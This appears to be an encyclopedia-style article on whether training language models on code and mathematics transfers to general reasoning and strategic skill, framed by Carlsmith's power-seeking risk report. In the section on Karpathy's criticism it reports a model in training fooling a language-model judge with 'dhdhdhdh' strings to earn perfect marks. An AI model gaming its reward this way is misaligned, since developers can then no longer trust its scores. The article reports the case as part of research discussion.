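# Cross-domain transfer from training AI on code and mathematics to general reasoning

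## How models are trained on code and mathematics, and what counts as transfer

In artificial intelligence, cross-domain transfer is a gain on one kind of task caused by training on another kind. The term is used most often for large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These models learn from enormous quantities of text and then practise on selected tasks, many of them in code and mathematics, where a computer can check the result. Researchers disagree about how far practice in competition mathematics and bug fixing improves a model at other tasks, such as legal analysis, project planning, or negotiating on a user's behalf.

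The disagreement matters for AI safety. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2021) asked whether developers could keep useful systems specialised. Carlsmith thought a system skilled at one kind of scientific research, but not at hacking, persuasion, investing or military strategy, would be much less dangerous than a general one and about as useful for curing cancer. The report found economic and technical pressures both for and against specialisation. Whether developers can keep systems specialised depends partly on transfer. If practice on narrow, profitable tasks produces broad strategic skill whatever the developer intends, then choosing narrow tasks does not keep a system narrow.

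### The stages of training

Most companies publish little about how they build their models, but the Allen Institute for AI released the data, code and intermediate versions for the family of models described in *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025). The models have 7 and 32 billion parameters, which are the numbers adjusted during training.

Pretraining comes first and takes longest. The model learns to predict each next token, which is a word or a piece of one, in a very large body of text and code. Olmo 3 was trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens at this stage. Two shorter runs followed, one on 100 billion tokens weighted towards code, mathematics and general knowledge, and one on long documents. The result is a base model, which has learned a great deal but is not yet good at following instructions. Researchers also use "base model" to mean whatever model they had before the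 further training they want to study.

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model imitates worked answers. For Olmo 3 Think, the version that writes out its reasoning before it answers, these included long chains of reasoning. The team then used preference tuning on 200,000 prompts, training the model to favour a strong model's answer to each prompt over a much weaker model's.

In the last stage, reinforcement learning (RL), the model makes attempts at a task, a checker scores them, and training makes the successful ones more likely. When a program can check the attempts, researchers call this RL with verifiable rewards. The RL stage for Olmo 3 Think used about 105,000 prompts, a little over half of them in mathematics and code. The rest covered instructions with checkable constraints and general chat, where a second language model scored the responses. On a cluster of 1,024 graphics chips,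 training the 32-billion-parameter model took about 47 days for the base stages and about 9 days for everything after them.

These proportions matter for transfer because a model that starts RL on mathematics has already been trained on trillions of tokens of text, including text about law, medicine, war and commerce. If the model later improves in one of those fields, RL may have taught it something new or made what it had already learned easier to use.

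### One step of reinforcement learning

The Chinese company DeepSeek gave figures for the procedure in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It trained its model DeepSeek-R1-Zero with RL directly after pretraining, without SFT. At each training step, the model wrote 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, 512 in all. The attempts differ because the model draws each token at random according to its learned probabilities.

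A rule-based program then scored every attempt. It compared the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known one, and it ran code against prepared test cases. It also rewarded putting the reasoning between the required markers, with the same weight as correctness, but nothing scored the quality of the reasoning.

Next, the algorithm compared the 16 attempts at a question with one another. If *r* is the reward of one attempt, its advantage is

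*A* = (*r* − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are right and, leaving the format reward aside, each earns 1 while the others earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make the tokens in the correct attempts more probable and those in the wrong attempts less probable. A cap limits how much any one step can gain from this shift, and a small penalty discourages the model from moving far from a recent copy of itself. DeepSeek repeated this for 10,400 steps.

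If all 16 attempts succeed, or all fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question, so developers choose difficulty carefully. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI laboratories and at start-ups that build training tasks. They heard that buyers want the model to succeed at least 2 or 3% of the time, and that one might retire a task once the success rate reaches about 70%. Dividing by the standard deviation also gives a single success among 16 attempts an advantage of about +3.87, more than twice the figure above. Ettinger and colleagues dropped the division for Olmo 3 because it gives undue weight to very hard or very easy questions.

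DeepSeek-R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over the training run. This score is Pass@1, the share of problems solved in a single attempt. A related measure, Pass@N, is the share solved in at least one of N attempts. The two can change by different amounts, since training might make the model regularly solve problems it once solved only rarely, without enabling it to solve any new ones.

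### Why companies favour code and mathematics

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Wei argues that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. Wei lists five properties that help: people agree on what a good solution is, checking takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the check tracks real quality closely, and solutions can be ranked rather than just passed or failed. Contest problems with an answer key and programs with thorough tests have the first four, and averaging over many problems provides something like the fifth. A new diet has almost none of them, since it is easy to propose but takes years to test.

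Mathematics is also attractive for SFT because it is one of the few subjects in which developers can produce long worked solutions in bulk and verify them, as *Does Learning Mathematical Problem-Solving Generalize to Broader Reasoning?* (2025) notes. Code is commercially attractive because customers pay for programming tools. An outside tracker put the annualised revenue of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, at about $15.1 billion on August 10, 2026, according to 鉅亨網's *退訂潮？Claude Code增速自逾600%驟降至5.2% 後續留存率才是關鍵* (2026), a Taiwanese financial news report that also described a sharp slowdown in the tool's growth.

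Models have improved quickly at both code and mathematics. Claude was writing 90% of its own code by October 2026, according to *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026), an article in the French trade publication LeMagIT on Anthropic's filing for its stock-market listing. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, cautioned in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, an interview with the podcaster Patel, that writing 90% of the lines is a much weaker achievement than doing 90% of a software engineer's tasks. In mathematics, even small open models have improved greatly. Olmo 3.1 Think, with 32 billion parameters, scored 78.1% on the 2025 AIME, compared with 0.9% for the previous generation's model of the same size.

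Laboratories now train models on more than code and mathematics. Barber and Denain report rapid growth in training on office work, such as building a pivot table or updating customer records. One founder told them that laboratories concentrate on "what's valuable and what is quantifiable", and work in office software is both. As training covers more kinds of tasks, transfer becomes harder to study, because a gain on a test counts as transfer only if the model was not trained on that kind of task.

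### Near transfer, far transfer and format gain

Transfer is near when the test closely resembles the training tasks and far when the two share little on the surface. A model that is trained on school word problems and then does better on contest algebra shows near transfer. If the same training improved its reading of a contract, the transfer would be far. The difference is a matter of degree. Researchers also use the rougher terms in-domain, for tests of the same kind as the training tasks, and out-of-domain, for tests of a different kind.

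Transfer can also be negative. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (Luo, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the settings in which researchers train AI by RL, distinguishes positive transfer, in which learning one task speeds up learning another through shared sub-skills, from interference, in which training on conflicting tasks lowers performance. DeepSeek found that R1-Zero, after RL focused narrowly on reasoning tasks, had limited ability in writing and in answering open-domain questions, and it added further training stages to make its finished model, DeepSeek-R1. Such a weakness may not be interference, since the training may simply have failed to help. Telling the two apart requires comparing the trained model with its base model on the same test.

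Even that comparison can mislead, because a test score depends on how a program reads the answer. A format gain is a higher score that comes from answering in the expected form rather than from better reasoning. *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) gives an example in which two models correctly answer a science question about average speed. The base model names option B in an ordinary sentence, while the RL-trained model puts the letter B in a box, as it learned to do in mathematics training. A scoring program that reads only boxes marks the base model wrong. With that program, the measured accuracy gain from RL over 500 questions from the same test was 30.6 percentage points. When Lyu rescored the same outputs with a program that accepts a stated answer in either form, the gain was 9.8 points, so the other 20.8 points were format gain.

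Across four pairs of base and RL-trained models with 7 billion parameters, Lyu found that 82% of the reported gain on multiple-choice tests outside mathematics was format gain. The figure was 77% when other language models read the answers without seeing the key. On a larger pair, with 32 billion parameters and a different training recipe, almost none of the gain was format gain. The share therefore depends on the model, the prompt and the scoring program, so readers cannot discount every published result by a fixed amount. It also depends on the length of training. In the experiments in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), formatting changed first and reasoning improved more slowly, so gains from a short run are especially likely to come from format.

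### From reasoning to strategic competence

Strategic competence is the ability to pursue a goal over a long time in a changing setting that contains other actors with their own aims. It requires planning many steps ahead and modelling other actors, which means working out what they know, want and are likely to do. It also requires managing limited money, time and attention, and adapting when events upset the plan. Luo and colleagues similarly distinguish planning, which they describe as simulating future outcomes before acting, from strategy, which requires modelling the intentions and beliefs of others.

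A contest problem in mathematics exercises few of these abilities, because it states everything the solver needs, nobody works against the solver, and nothing changes halfway through. Large programming jobs exercise more of them, since they take many steps and tests fail unexpectedly, but the code isn't an agent pursuing its own goals.

The argument that narrow training must produce strategic competence therefore runs through a chain:

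narrow checkable training → better general reasoning → better planning → strategic competence

Each arrow is a separate empirical claim, and any one of them could fail while the others hold. Training on mathematics might improve a model's reasoning about logic puzzles but leave it poor at organising a month of work. A model might plan well alone but bargain badly with others. Losses also compound. If, hypothetically, half of the improvement carried over at each arrow, one eighth would remain after all three. AlphaGo, which mastered the board game Go, shows that a program can plan well without wider strategic understanding. Carlsmith counts it as a planner because it uses a model of the game to choose its moves, but points out that this model covers only the Go board.

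A company can also bypass the chain by training its model directly on negotiation or on running a business. The company would then have deliberately trained strategic skill, so the model's having it would be little evidence about whether narrow training must lead to it.

Transfer from code and mathematics concerns a model's competence, which also differs from its inclinations. Carlsmith gives the example of an AI system that trades shares. Losing money because it misjudged a price is a failure of competence, while pursuing an aim its designers never intended is a problem with its objectives. Carlsmith compares the first to an employee who gives a bad presentation and the second to an employee who steals from the company. A model could be an excellent strategist with no tendency to seek power, or it could have that tendency but be too inept to act on it.

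### Why commercial models cannot settle the question

The strongest models have had a great deal of training on code and have also become better at many other things, but nobody outside the companies that own them can say which training caused which improvement. Barber and Denain found that laboratories build some training tasks in-house partly to keep their priorities confidential. Even the companies that sell training tasks often don't know how customers use them, and one founder said the question would be "pretty hard to answer". The tasks on sale include imitations of Airbnb, Excel and a Bloomberg financial terminal. When a new model plans a trip or analyses a company better than the last one did, the cause may be transfer from code, direct practice, a larger pretraining run, or all three.

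Using models with published parameters removes only part of this difficulty, because their makers often keep the training data private. Ettinger and colleagues warn that such data may contain the very test questions researchers later use. A spurious reward can then raise scores as much as a true one, because the training only has to bring out answers the model has already seen. They therefore used RL to train separate models from one Olmo 3 base model on mathematics, code, following precise instructions and a general mix, after removing overlaps with the earlier training data.

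Controlled experiments of this sort change one ingredient and hold everything else fixed. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) trained Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters, on mathematics alone and then tested it on other subjects. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) trained one copy of a Qwen model on 48,000 mathematics problems and another on the same problems plus 5,000 in programming, so a difference between the copies suggests an effect of the code. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) instead gave copies of a model with about 1 billion parameters different amounts of pretraining, followed by SFT on mathematical reasoning and then RL.

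These designs give clearer results but are smaller in scale. The Qwen runs with and without code lasted 200 steps, compared with 10,400 for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, and the models are small compared with commercial ones. A positive result shows that transfer can happen, though the size of the effect may differ in a larger model. Failure to find transfer is harder to interpret, because the training may have been too short or the model too small for it to appear.

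## The view that broad ability grows out of checkable tasks

People who hold the most optimistic view of transfer argue that a model that practises thousands of different kinds of checkable task should become good at learning and solving problems in general, including problems whose answers no program can check. They think this depends on variety, and usually concede that narrow training generalises poorly. They expect a model that has practised only contest mathematics to improve mostly at contest mathematics.

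### Two routes to general ability

Ngo (2020), in *AGI safety from first principles*, distinguished two ways developers might build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks, including tasks with little data to learn from. On the task-based route, developers optimise a system for each task separately. Ngo compared this to electricity, a general technology that engineers have to adapt to each use. The programs that played StarCraft, Dota and Go fitted this route because each performed well only at a game it had played a vast number of times. On the generalisation-based route, a system handles a new task with little or no training on it by carrying over skills from earlier ones. Ngo's example was GPT-2, a language model released by OpenAI in 2019, which learned only to predict the next word and then achieved record results on many other language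 tasks without specific training for them. The two routes are ends of a spectrum, since people can divide work into tasks in many ways.

Ngo expected the task-based route to work well where data is plentiful, and perhaps to automate most of the tasks in medicine, law and mathematics. Running a company is harder because decisions about strategy and hiring depend on the industry, the competitors, the government and how all of these will change over decades. Nobody can simulate that much of the world, and there are far too few chief executives to provide the experience RL needs, which is often billions of steps. An AI chief executive would therefore have to learn from other, data-rich tasks, such as following instructions in a simulated world, which might teach it to plan and to adapt quickly.

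Humans are the precedent for this view. Evolution gave our ancestors the ability to learn fast, perceive, move and deal with one another, and childhood refines those abilities. Almost none of this learning involves the work that adults do for a living, but people can still become good chief executives because their skills are general enough to reuse. Ngo singled out abstraction, the skill of finding the structure that different situations share.

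The human precedent shows that general ability can arise this way, but not that it usually does. Ngo called it fortunate that human skills weren't too specific to the ancestral environment. Other animals also evolved in varied surroundings, but did not become able to run companies. Our ancestors also lived among rivals and allies, and some researchers have suggested that a social arms race was necessary for human social intelligence. Ngo answered that developers could recreate such an arms race in training. That would mean training a model on interactions with other actors, which are very different from contest mathematics.

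### From GPT-1 to GPT-2

Amodei makes a similar argument from the history of language models. In the interview with Patel, Amodei said GPT-1 learned from roughly a billion words of literary text, probably fan fiction. Models trained on such narrow collections got better at predicting that sort of writing but not much better at predicting other sorts. For GPT-2, OpenAI gathered pages from across the web by following links on the discussion site Reddit, and Amodei said generalisation appeared only then. Given a list of house sizes and prices, GPT-2 would continue the pattern, in effect fitting a rough line to the figures, although it had never seen that exact task.

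Amodei says RL is now repeating this history. Companies began with mathematics contests, moved on to code and are adding many other kinds of task. They collect many tasks so that the model will generalise beyond them. They aren't trying to teach it every skill it will need, just as they never tried to show it every possible sentence in pretraining. Jang's *Just Ask for Generalization* (2021) had stated the underlying principle that large amounts of diverse data matter more to generalisation than clever model design.

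Sholto Douglas, who works on scaling up RL at Anthropic, made much the same comparison in a 2025 interview with Patel, *Is RL + LLMs enough for AGI?* When models were the size of GPT-2, developers got far better results by fine-tuning a copy for each purpose. By the time of GPT-4, a single broadly trained model generalised better than the smaller specialists. RL-trained models are strongest where they have practised most, and Douglas expected this unevenness to fade in a similar way as companies use more computing power for RL.

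Douglas also explained why earlier successes of RL had not led to broad ability. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go and chess, received a clear reward after every game, but it knew nothing of language or the wider world, so it had no way to earn a first reward on a real task. Pretraining gives a language model enough understanding to succeed at some real tasks some of the time, and RL can build on those successes.

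Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL*, estimated how much practice the analogy would require. They thought that the skills models were then gaining from RL deteriorated rapidly outside the settings in which the models had practised, and that training across thousands of diverse environments would change that. An environment here is a setting in which a model acts and a program scores the result. DeepSeek-R1 practised on about 600,000 mathematics problems, which would take a person about six years of continuous work at five minutes each. By their estimate, using as much computing power for RL as companies use for pretraining would require roughly 10,000 years' worth of tasks. Varied text for pretraining was already available on the web, but somebody has to build each RL task and a way to score it. Barnett and colleagues proposed producing tasks in bulk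 by having models recreate existing software, because a program can compare the copy's behaviour with the original's.

The GPT analogy doesn't isolate the effect of more varied data, because GPT-2 was also a much larger model than GPT-1 and learned from much more text. Amodei's own general theory of progress, written in 2017 as "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis", treats computing power, the quantity of data and the length of training as separate factors alongside a broad distribution of data.

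GPT-2 also trained on a wider range of material. A scrape of the web contains contracts, love letters and histories of wars, so GPT-2 had seen at least a little of most kinds of writing. RL with verifiable rewards covers a narrower range. Even when a second language model does the scoring, a whole category of work is left out of training, and the model has to generalize to it from the tasks it was trained on.

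### From checkable to uncheckable work

Amodei told Patel that models already generalise substantially from tasks that can be checked to tasks that can't. He gave no examples, and any evidence is inside Anthropic. The company would also profit if the claim is true, because a model that can do nearly everything has a much larger market than one limited to checkable work. By Amodei's figures, Anthropic's revenue rose from about $100 million to $9–10 billion over 2024 and 2025. Barnett and colleagues also have a financial interest, since their company, Mechanize, builds RL environments. These interests don't make the claims false, and Amodei has also argued for restraint, as in CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI is a "warning sign that we need to slow down"* (2026).

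Amodei's one doubt is whether models will succeed at work that is hard to verify, such as planning a mission to Mars, making a discovery as fundamental as the gene-editing technique CRISPR, or writing a novel. In the interview with Patel, Amodei put the chance of a "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years at 90%. The remaining 10% covered this doubt and outside shocks, such as an invasion of Taiwan. Amodei was almost certain that models have a path to doing hard-to-verify work. If they don't, they would master all the checkable tasks and many of the others, but not everything people do.

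Much real work can be checked only in part. Douglas thought an AI was more likely to win a Nobel Prize than a Pulitzer Prize for a novel, because research has many steps that people can check along the way. If this is right, models should improve first at work with many such steps, whatever the subject.

### A quick learner in shallow fields

Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, described in a 2026 interview with Patel (*Ryan Greenblatt*) how the generalisation might come about. He imagines training a model in a huge number of unfamiliar settings, where it has to work out its situation, learn from feedback and manage limited resources, and where a mistake can leave it much worse off. The skill that helps in all of these settings is learning a new job quickly.

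Greenblatt's example is an engineer at TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker. The training would include nothing from TSMC's factories. The model would learn about them on the job through a scaled-up version of in-context learning, in which a language model picks up facts and patterns from the text it is given without changing its parameters. Models already do something similar with software. Greenblatt estimates that in an hour a model can understand a large codebase about as well as a person does after a few weeks, though not as well as someone who has worked on it for two years.

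Quick learning is enough only if most jobs don't demand long immersion. Greenblatt thinks they don't, because although mathematics and physics depend on deep ideas that are hard to come by, most fields are shallow enough for a clever generalist with a few core skills to get going quickly. When Patel doubted that a bright graduate could negotiate a deal with Iran, Greenblatt replied that someone good at picking up new fields, with time to practise and talk to people, would do a pretty good job. The disagreement is partly about human ability, so evidence of how well talented outsiders do in diplomacy or business could partly settle it.

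Amodei also responds to a related objection, that a system that learned as people do wouldn't need trillions of words or a special environment for learning Excel. He argues that a person starts life with a brain shaped by evolution, while a model starts from random numbers. He therefore places pretraining and RL somewhere between evolution and an individual's learning, and in-context learning somewhere between a person's long-term and short-term learning. If he is right, the amount of data a model needs in training is little evidence of how quickly it can learn afterward.

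Greenblatt also points out that between GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, and Anthropic's Mythos, models improved a great deal even at work that is hard to verify, such as writing essays. Greenblatt told Patel that it was hard to name any cognitive task at which AI had not improved at all, but acknowledged that models can remain significantly worse than professionals at parts of their jobs.

The improvement is broad, but in commercial models it is hard to tell how much comes from transfer and how much from better pretraining and direct practice. Greenblatt's April 2026 post for Redwood Research, *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, gives a reason to think that transfer explains only part of it. The post describes models' taste and judgment, meaning their instincts in cases that aren't straightforward, as quite bad in many domains and improving much more slowly than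 their ability to carry out long tasks. Greenblatt's tentative explanation is that judgment comes mostly from pretraining or from RL in the same domain, and doesn't currently carry over well between domains. If so, some of the gain in essay writing since GPT-4 has little to do with practice on code and mathematics.

### The argument and its predictions

Put together, the view amounts to this argument:

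1. Developers can use RL to improve a model at almost any task that a program can check, and more training keeps improving it.
2. They can build checkable tasks of very many kinds, well beyond mathematics and code.
3. A model that trains on enough kinds of task acquires general skills, such as sizing up an unfamiliar situation and learning from feedback, instead of a separate knack for each kind.
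4. Those skills, together with the knowledge the model gained in pretraining, are enough for most other work, including work that no program can check.
5. Therefore, training on enough kinds of checkable task gives a model broad ability, without anyone training it on every task.

Few people dispute that RL improves a model at the tasks it practises. Amodei told Patel that performance on a wide variety of RL tasks rises with the logarithm of training time, so each tenfold increase in training adds about the same amount. This would hold even if none of the improvement transferred to other tasks. The argument for transfer rests mainly on the idea that training on a wide range of tasks produces general skill. A model that practises only contest problems can do well by recognising the standard types of problem. That method doesn't work across contests, spreadsheets and simulated factories, so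 training on all of them should favour the skills they have in common.

The training tasks must be of many kinds, not just numerous. Barnett and colleagues doubt that even a model able to complete highly complex software projects would be competent at high-level management or at planning outside software. Someone can therefore believe that broad ability grows out of checkable tasks and still deny that training on code and mathematics alone must produce broad strategic skill. On this view, commercial training leads to such skill only if companies train on a wide enough range of work, which they have a motive to do because customers will pay for many kinds of work.

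If training on many kinds of tasks produces general ability, models should need less practice on each new kind. They should also improve on kinds that developers deliberately hold out of training, which Greenblatt recommends checking. Adding a new kind of task should help unrelated work more than adding more tasks of a kind already used. Greenblatt still expects large differences between domains, with models far ahead of people at work that gives fast feedback and only competent at much of the rest.

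Supporters disagree about the pace. Barnett and colleagues expect a sudden gain in adaptability like the one GPT-3 brought. In a September 2025 Redwood Research post, *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up*, Greenblatt thought a rapid improvement in RL environments was unlikely to push progress above its existing trend.

In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, said that in a failure, models would be extremely good at anything people turn into a benchmark or an environment, but a stubborn gap would remain between those settings and the real world. Millidge thought this unlikely because RL already produces some generalisation in practice. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI and now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, agreed that progress might stall in this way. He described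 a cycle in which a new model amazes people for about a month, until they run into its weaker judgment or its inability to check its own work, and said the cycle might repeat more times than people expect.

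## The view that gains stay close to the training tasks

Other researchers accept that RL can make a model extremely good at scored tasks, including difficult mathematics, but expect most of the benefit to stay close to the tasks the model trained on. If they are right, a company that wants a model to prepare accounts, manage a project or negotiate a contract will have to train it for each of those jobs.

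### Sutskever's two students

In November 2025 Ilya Sutskever, co-founder of OpenAI and later of Safe Superintelligence, told Patel in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He was trying to explain why models did so well on hard tests but still made elementary mistakes in use. In one example, a programmer asks a model to fix a bug and the model introduces another. When the programmer points out the new bug, the model brings back the old one.

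Sutskever attributes the gap to two causes. The first is that developers have to choose the tasks for RL, whereas in pretraining they use nearly all the text they can get. He suspects that they take inspiration for the RL tasks, perhaps without meaning to, from the tests on which others will judge the model at its release. The second is that models generalise poorly. If they generalised well, practising for the tests would improve them at everything else too, and there would be no gap.

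Sutskever illustrated this by comparing two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours, solves all the problems, memorises the techniques and becomes one of the best. The other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Patel and Sutskever agreed that the second student would probably have the better career. Models resemble the first student but are drilled even more heavily, because developers collect every contest problem they can find and then generate variations to train on.

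Sutskever said the less drilled student had the "it" factor before the 100 hours, but didn't define it further. He doesn't think evolution alone explains it. Evolution might explain why people see and move so well, since their ancestors needed those abilities for millions of years. But people also reliably learn mathematics and programming, which didn't exist until recently, so he infers that people have a better way of learning. A teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours without anyone scoring each attempt, because the teenager already has a sense of how well the driving is going. Sutskever thinks developers could give machines a comparable ability, but declined to describe how.

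The interview provides little evidence, only an anecdote about bugs, an analogy, and the observation that models' economic impact lagged behind their test scores. Slow adoption could also explain that lag. Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, rejects this explanation, arguing that companies hire new people all the time and that a model with human abilities would be easier to bring in than a person, since it could read a company's files in minutes.

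### Two levels of ability

Some proponents divide a model's ability into two levels. In their view, pretraining produces moderate, somewhat general skill, and RL produces much higher skill, but only on the kinds of task that developers train the model on. They argue that the model can adapt to a new kind of task only through in-context learning, which draws on the lower, pretrained level.

If this view is correct, more RL improves models on the tasks they are trained on but not on other tasks, and developers have to add training data for each area where a model is weak. More pretraining would help everywhere, but the supply of natural text is limited. Proponents accept that the limits of RL could change within a few years, for example if models learned to set up and run RL on themselves.

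Sutskever is less sure that pretraining is general. Patel suggested that it might just be like 10,000 hours of practice that developers get without extra work, because the text already contains examples of almost everything. Sutskever replied that it is very hard to tell how a model relies on its pretraining data, so a mistake might come from the data having few relevant examples.

### Why anyone builds an Excel environment

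Patel bases an argument on the market for RL environments, such as those that teach models to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel. Patel points out that people don't need to practice on every piece of software they might one day use, and concludes that either models will soon learn on the job, which would make this training pointless, or they won't, in which case AI that can do most human work isn't close.

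Patel considers two replies. The first is that companies need only enough of this training to build an automated AI researcher, which would then solve the learning problem. Patel finds it implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn would solve a problem people have failed to solve for most of a century, and adds that automating AI research does not require teaching a model to make consultants' slides. The second is that teaching a common skill once is more efficient than having every copy of a model learn it separately. Patel accepts this for browsers and terminals, but thinks its proponents underrate how much of a job is specific to one workplace.

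Patel describes a dinner with a biologist whose work included looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher at the table replied that image classification is a textbook problem and that a model could easily be trained for it. Patel argues that the training would have to fit the way this laboratory prepares its slides, and that somebody would have to repeat the exercise for the next small task. He thinks people are valuable because they don't need this kind of custom training for each task.

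The market for training environments shows that transfer is incomplete, but gives little indication of how incomplete. Companies might buy Excel training to make a model more reliable at something it could already do, or, as Amodei says, to add breadth so that the model generalises. In the 2026 debate that Patel published as *Human level AIs might build runaway superintelligences by 2032*, Greenblatt offered the impression that randomly chosen training environments look very different from how people use the finished model, and that transfer, together with a little realistic data, makes up for the difference.

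The two also disagreed about how much progress depends on the human experts who write the environments and worked answers. Patel cited a press report that Google was paying close to $2 billion for Mechanize, Barnett and colleagues' company. Greenblatt estimated that the leading companies spend 10 or 20 times as much on computing power as on data, and that dropping the last two doublings of expert data wouldn't make a huge difference to AI research. Patel answered that the economy would stop without oil, even though oil is only about 1.5% of it. Spending shares can't settle the disagreement, because an input can be essential even when companies spend relatively little on it.

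### Tasks that don't fit in a box

A training environment isolates a task so that a model can try it many times at little cost. Patel doubts that developers can build one for running a successful business, having a profitable day in the markets or negotiating a trade deal. Such tasks take a long time, and their outcomes depend on people outside the environment. This also makes testing hard, since a company that can't score a task can't easily find out whether skill has transferred to it.

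Greenblatt replied that, besides testing a model on held-out environments, developers could watch what it does in real settings over a few days as a guide to what it would do over longer periods. Greenblatt also argued that the gap might not matter much, because AI that was superb at designing chips, robots and factories could transform the world even if it was poor at politics. Greenblatt thus conceded that a model could be enormously capable without being good at the kind of strategy that matters for bargaining or government.

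A reader's comment on Patel's December 2025 essay suggested a way around the need for so much practice. A company could run tens of thousands of copies of a model, gather what they all learn and train the next version on it. Even if the model needed 1,000 times as much experience as a person, the copies together might still learn a new job faster. The commenter gave winning a war as an exception, because nobody can send 1,000 copies into 1,000 different wars. Strategic skills are especially likely to be exceptions, since the events that test them are often rare and costly.

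### Karpathy's criticism of reinforcement learning

Andrej Karpathy, an early member of OpenAI, told Patel in *AGI is still a decade away* that RL is "terrible", but that everything before it was much worse. If a model makes 100 attempts at a mathematics problem and three reach the right answer, training makes every token in those three attempts more likely, including the model's wrong turns.

Karpathy described training on a verdict of right or wrong as "sucking supervision through a straw". Such a verdict carries at most one bit of information, and if the model succeeds only 3% of the time, the average is about 0.19 bits for an attempt that can run to thousands of tokens. A person who solved the problem would review the work and decide which parts had gone well, but Karpathy saw nothing equivalent in the language models of 2025.

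This makes RL slow and noisy, but does not necessarily confine its gains to the training tasks. Over enough attempts, useful steps turn up more often in successes than wrong turns do, so the noise averages out. Sutskever similarly conceded to Patel that scoring progress partway through a task would make RL more efficient, but that anything this achieves is also possible without it, only more slowly. The criticism is strongest when there are few attempts to average over. Patel gave the example of a founder who learns after ten years whether a business has succeeded. The founder gains a great deal of wisdom, but very little of it comes from that single result.

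Developers could score the intermediate steps as well as the result, but then something has to judge unfinished work. Many use a second language model, and Karpathy warned that the model in training finds ways to fool it. In one case, the judge suddenly began giving perfect marks to mathematics solutions that started sensibly and then turned into strings of "dhdhdhdh", because it had never seen such text. Developers can train the judge to reject that string, but other strings will still fool it. Karpathy thought this kind of training might work for 10 or 20 steps, but not for 100 or 1,000. The method still has some use, since the Olmo 3 team scored general chat with a language model.

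The problem with judges supports the sceptical view more directly than the problem with credit does, because developers need a judge for exactly the work that no program can check. But Karpathy doesn't claim that RL teaches only tricks. Willison (2025) quotes his review of that year, which says that models trained on mathematics and code puzzles learn by themselves to break a problem into intermediate steps and go back and forth until they work it out. Habits like these could be useful in many fields.

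### How well people transfer what they learn

In more than a century of research, psychologists have mostly found that human skill doesn't transfer easily, contrary to what Sutskever's comparison with people suggests.

In 1901 Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth had people practise estimating the areas of rectangles, telling them the true area after each guess. The practice helped less when they estimated the areas of other shapes. Thorndike and Woodworth concluded that practice in one task helps with another only to the extent that the two share identical elements. Psychologists still use this common-elements theory to explain why near transfer is common and far transfer is rare.

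More recent researchers have pooled many experiments in meta-analyses, which report effects in standard deviations. An effect of 0.5 means that the trained group scored half a standard deviation above the comparison group on average. In *The Cognitive Benefits of Learning Computer Programming*, Scherer, Siddiq and Sánchez Viveros (2019) combined 105 studies with 9,139 participants, most of them school pupils. The lessons lasted 25 hours on average. They raised programming skill, classed as near transfer, by 0.75 and other skills by 0.47.

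The second figure, for far transfer, depends heavily on the comparison group. The effect was 0.64 when the other pupils had no special lessons, but 0.15 when they had some other teaching. The larger effect would put the average programming pupil ahead of about 74% of the comparison group, and the smaller one ahead of about 56%. Much of the apparent benefit may therefore come from extra attention, novelty or the expectation of doing well.

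Sala and Gobet (2017), in *Does Far Transfer Exist?*, found the same pattern in children who learned music or trained their working memory, the ability to hold and use information for a short time.

| Training | Far transfer compared with no special activity | Far transfer compared with another activity | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 0.64 | 0.15 | Scherer and colleagues |
| Music | 0.25 | 0.03 | Sala and Gobet |
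| Working memory | 0.18 | 0.05 | Sala and Gobet |

Chess lessons had an overall effect size of 0.34, but the effect was 0.10 in the only chess study with an active comparison group. Near transfer was much stronger. Working-memory training had an effect size of 0.44 on other memory tasks, even against an active comparison group.

In *Cognitive Training*, Gobet and Sala (2022) later analysed memory training, video games, music, chess and exercise games, and found average far transfer of 0.12 before corrections. It fell to 0.00 when they used only active comparison groups and corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results. Their analysis didn't include programming, for which the evidence is a little more favourable. Scherer and colleagues found gains of 0.57 in mathematics and 0.37 in reasoning, but none in literacy (−0.02). These figures combine studies with active and passive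 comparison groups. Some of the gain in mathematics is also nearer transfer than it sounds, because several studies taught children to draw geometric shapes with the programming language Logo and then tested them on geometry.

Even arithmetic may not carry over from one setting to another. In *Children's arithmetic skills do not transfer between applied and academic mathematics* (2025), Banerjee, Bhattacharjee and colleagues surveyed 1,436 children who worked in markets in Kolkata and Delhi. Nearly all handled complex calculations well at work, but they did worse on abstract problems like those set in school. Schoolchildren without jobs did better on simple abstract problems, yet only 1% solved a market problem that more than a third of the working children got right. The study compared existing groups instead of assigning children to different training, so the groups may have differed in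 other ways.

### What this does to the comparison with models

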